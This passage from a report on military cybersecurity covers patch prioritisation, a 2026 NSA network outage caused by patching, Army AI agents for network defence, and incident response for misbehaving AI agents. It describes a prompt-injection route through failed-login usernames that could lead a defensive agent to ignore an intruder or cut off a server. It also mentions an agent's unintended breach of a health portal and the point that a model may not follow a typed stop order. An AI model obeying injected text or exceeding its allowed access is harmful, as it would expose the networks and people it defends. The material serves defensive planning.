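The team would have 6,190 flaws to fix, of which attackers would use only a fifth, and would miss another 140 that attackers did use. The 1.4% figure counts only known attacks, on all kinds of organisation, so it will not include a flaw that a foreign intelligence service has used quietly against one ministry.

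The method also rates each flaw separately, which makes it less reliable when attackers chain several flaws together. How much a minor flaw matters depends on the network's other flaws, which the people who publish severity scores can't know. A network with 50 minor flaws has 19,600 possible groups of three. Most of these groups are no use to an attacker, but an AI agent can try far more of them than a human team could.

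However, the same fact helps defenders, since an attacker who needs three flaws in a row fails if any one of them is removed. If testers find ten routes to the server that manages everyone's logins, and eight of them use the same old service account, removing that account closes all eight, even if it appears on no severity list. Administrators who map these routes, with or without AI, can choose repairs by how many routes each would close. Mapping them requires an accurate record of the network, which Strategic Command lacked in 2008.

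A sensible order would be to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue first, then those on systems that outsiders can reach, and then those shared by many attack routes. Staff should remove unused software, which eliminates its flaws without patching. Patches do not prevent some ordinary attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services and stolen credentials in February to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

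### The NSA outage

Stanton wants operators to stop deferring patches, but patching can itself take systems down, as the National Security Agency found two months later. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, NSANet, the agency's internal network for sharing classified information, went down. The agency spoke of "routine maintenance", according to Toropin and Tucker (2026), in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that staff had been patching PHP, a programming language used in many websites and internal tools, and that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected".

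The disruption lasted three days. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the Tuesday evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logins put the most strain on the recovering network (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). By Friday the agency was working normally "with exceptions" (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026).

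The NSA said its most important capabilities had kept working, and anonymous sources told Matishak that intelligence work had continued. Nobody has independently confirmed either claim. Officials said there was no sign of a cyberattack. On the second day, it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the patches. Whatever the cause, the outage was damaging for an agency that advises others on security.

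One patch closing the headquarters is not a good reason to go back to deferring patches. An administrator chooses when to install a patch and can usually reverse it, while an intruder picks the worst moment and may stay for months. Long delays also make patches riskier, because a system five versions behind must take five sets of changes at once. Still, someone who had watched the headquarters close might well put off the next patch.

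To catch faulty patches, administrators usually install a patch on a copy of the system, then on a few real machines, and on the rest only if these restart and work properly. Each stage gives attackers more time. On a public-facing server on NIPRNet, where attackers may have a working exploit within a day, administrators may have to limit testing to a few hours and accept some risk of a crash. On an isolated network, where an attacker needs another way in, a delay of two or three days for testing usually does less harm than an outage would. In both cases, administrators should keep the previous version ready and know how long it takes to restore.

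A new version of an AI model calls for the same caution, though its failures are harder to notice than a server failing to restart. The model may start normally but fill in a form slightly differently, so that the next program rejects one order in 50. Before switching, staff can run both versions on last month's work, with the new version's tools turned off, and compare the results.

### AI agents that defend the network

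Human analysts can't read everything the Army's network sensors record, and attackers who use AI give them less time to react. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for this work. A colonel leads its staff of nearly a dozen. The task force began with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer. By October it had planned agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that searches networks for intruders, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

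The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed copy of the network where mistakes do no harm, while people check their actions and retrain them. The command has since let them work on the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that it treats each agent like a human operator with narrow duties and loosens the restrictions step by step. He said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far.

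This is a careful start, but Eubank's assurance depends on how closely people have been watching the agents. OpenAI's security team needed up to eight weeks to document its own agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The command has not said how many actions the agents have taken, how many of those actions people have checked, or what would count as straying. The decision to loosen a restriction would be easier to judge if the command set a standard in advance, such as 10,000 checked actions without a serious error.

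Under Project Griffin, the Army wants a system called IRON that takes in data from its sensors, recognises attacks and responds automatically through existing security software such as Microsoft Defender. More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army was about to announce two awards. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

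Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies that the Army needed help to keep these agents from increasing its attack surface, and warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that Sok called OpenAI's Hugging Face incident a reality check because nobody had intended that attack.

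Attackers have a simple way to reach such an agent, because it reads records of what they do. Many systems store the username typed in a failed login. An attacker could type an instruction to the agent instead of a name, much as in the Log4Shell attacks. If the agent obeyed, it might ignore the intruder or disconnect a healthy server. Designers can reduce this risk by having ordinary software pass the agent only fixed fields, such as the time, address and result of the login. But the agent would then lose some clues, since odd text in a username can be the best sign of an attack.

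Attackers can also test their attacks before launching them. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and make it more likely to escape detection. Attackers could do the same with any defensive agent they can buy or imitate.

In its request to companies, the Army requires IRON to keep an automatic record of every action. Administrators must be able to set confidence thresholds, which determine how certain the system has to be before it takes a particular kind of action. They must also have a switch that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds and a way to undo commands the agents have given.

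The thresholds will matter a lot because real attacks are rare among ordinary events. If the sensors record ten million events a day and an agent wrongly reacts to one in 100,000, it will take 100 mistaken actions a day. That would be tolerable if each mistake only made a user log in again, but cutting off a server each time would do more damage than most attackers do. A higher threshold prevents some of these mistakes but lets more real attacks through.

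Undoing an action has limits too, because software can restore a blocked connection but not the messages that failed to arrive while it was blocked. Stanton gave the example of an infantryman in contact with the enemy who depends on a radio at the far end of the network. If an agent changes a setting that Stanton doesn't understand, it might cut the soldier off, which he called an unacceptable risk. He won't allow an agent on his network unless its operators know what it is doing. He asked whether they could code and whether they understood "ports and protocols", the basic rules by which computers connect.

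Taken strictly, this rule would exclude every language model, because nobody can fully explain why a model chose a particular action. It is practical if it applies only to the actions. An operator can understand what an agent does without understanding the model if the agent may only lock an account, isolate an office computer or raise an alarm, but not if it writes and runs its own commands on a router. Stanton also suggested testing actions on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, to see their indirect effects. The copy helps only if someone keeps it up to date, and it may not show which patrol is using a link at that moment.

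Stanton agrees with the Army that static defences won't work against AI, so he can't demand human approval for every action. An agent could isolate a single office laptop without approval. A person should decide whether to isolate anything that carries other people's traffic, and units in combat should be able to mark links as off-limits to agents.

The AI systems that staff use for ordinary work also need monitoring. Useful records include who made each request, which documents the model received, which tools it tried to use and which requests the network blocked. These records can contain everything that users typed, so they need the same classification as the most sensitive material in them. Somebody also has to read them, because in several of the cases in GAO's 2018 report, the logs showed what the testers had done but no one had looked. A security team can check whether the records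 are being read by hiding a harmless instruction in a test document and measuring how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Responding to an incident

When an agent seems to be out of control, staff should first cut it off from outside, by blocking its connections and stopping the software that carries out its requests. They should not rely on a typed order to stop, because the model receives it as more text and may not follow it. They should usually leave the machine switched on, because cutting the power erases its working memory, which investigators may need. The person on duty at night should have the authority to cut off the agent without waiting for a senior officer.

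The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, including passwords, cryptographic keys and open sessions. An attacker may have copied them and could keep using them after the agent has stopped. Revoking them takes longer if the agent has been using a person's login, as the sources in the Accenture case described.

Staff then need to preserve the evidence before repairs begin. For an AI system, this includes the prompts, the documents it retrieved, its saved memory, its tool requests and the exact version of the model, as well as the usual network logs. Without the retrieved documents, investigators may never find the hidden instruction that caused the trouble. Staff should copy the evidence somewhere that neither the agent nor its former account can reach. The Pentagon's standard contract clause on cyber incidents, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to keep images of the affected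 systems for at least 90 days after reporting an incident.

The incident report is due within 72 hours. For contractors, that period starts when they discover the incident and includes weekends, so a team that finds a problem on Friday evening has until Monday evening. The team will rarely know the full story by then, but it can report what it has seen, which systems and data the agent could reach, and what it has switched off, and send corrections later. An early report also lets other offices search for the same malicious document, which may have reached their agents too.

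Restoring the system takes longer than restarting it because administrators have to close the route the attacker used, rebuild the affected machines from copies that predate the incident, and check every record the agent changed. They should also clear the agent's memory and remove the hostile document from the library, since otherwise the agent may read the same instruction again. Rerunning the red team's saved attacks, with the new one added, can give some evidence that the repair works. The agent could then return with read-only access and regain its other permissions after people have checked its work for a while.

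All this may take weeks, and the unit has to keep working without the AI system as soon as it is cut off. Consider a depot whose agent places 200 orders a day. If an order takes ten minutes by hand, one clerk can place only 48 in an eight-hour shift. The depot should decide beforehand which orders come first, perhaps parts for aircraft due to fly the next day, and who else can be called in. It also needs current lists of suppliers and stock that staff can open without the agent. A day of practice every few months would test the plan, which is useful because clerks who joined after the agent was installed may never have placed an order by hand.
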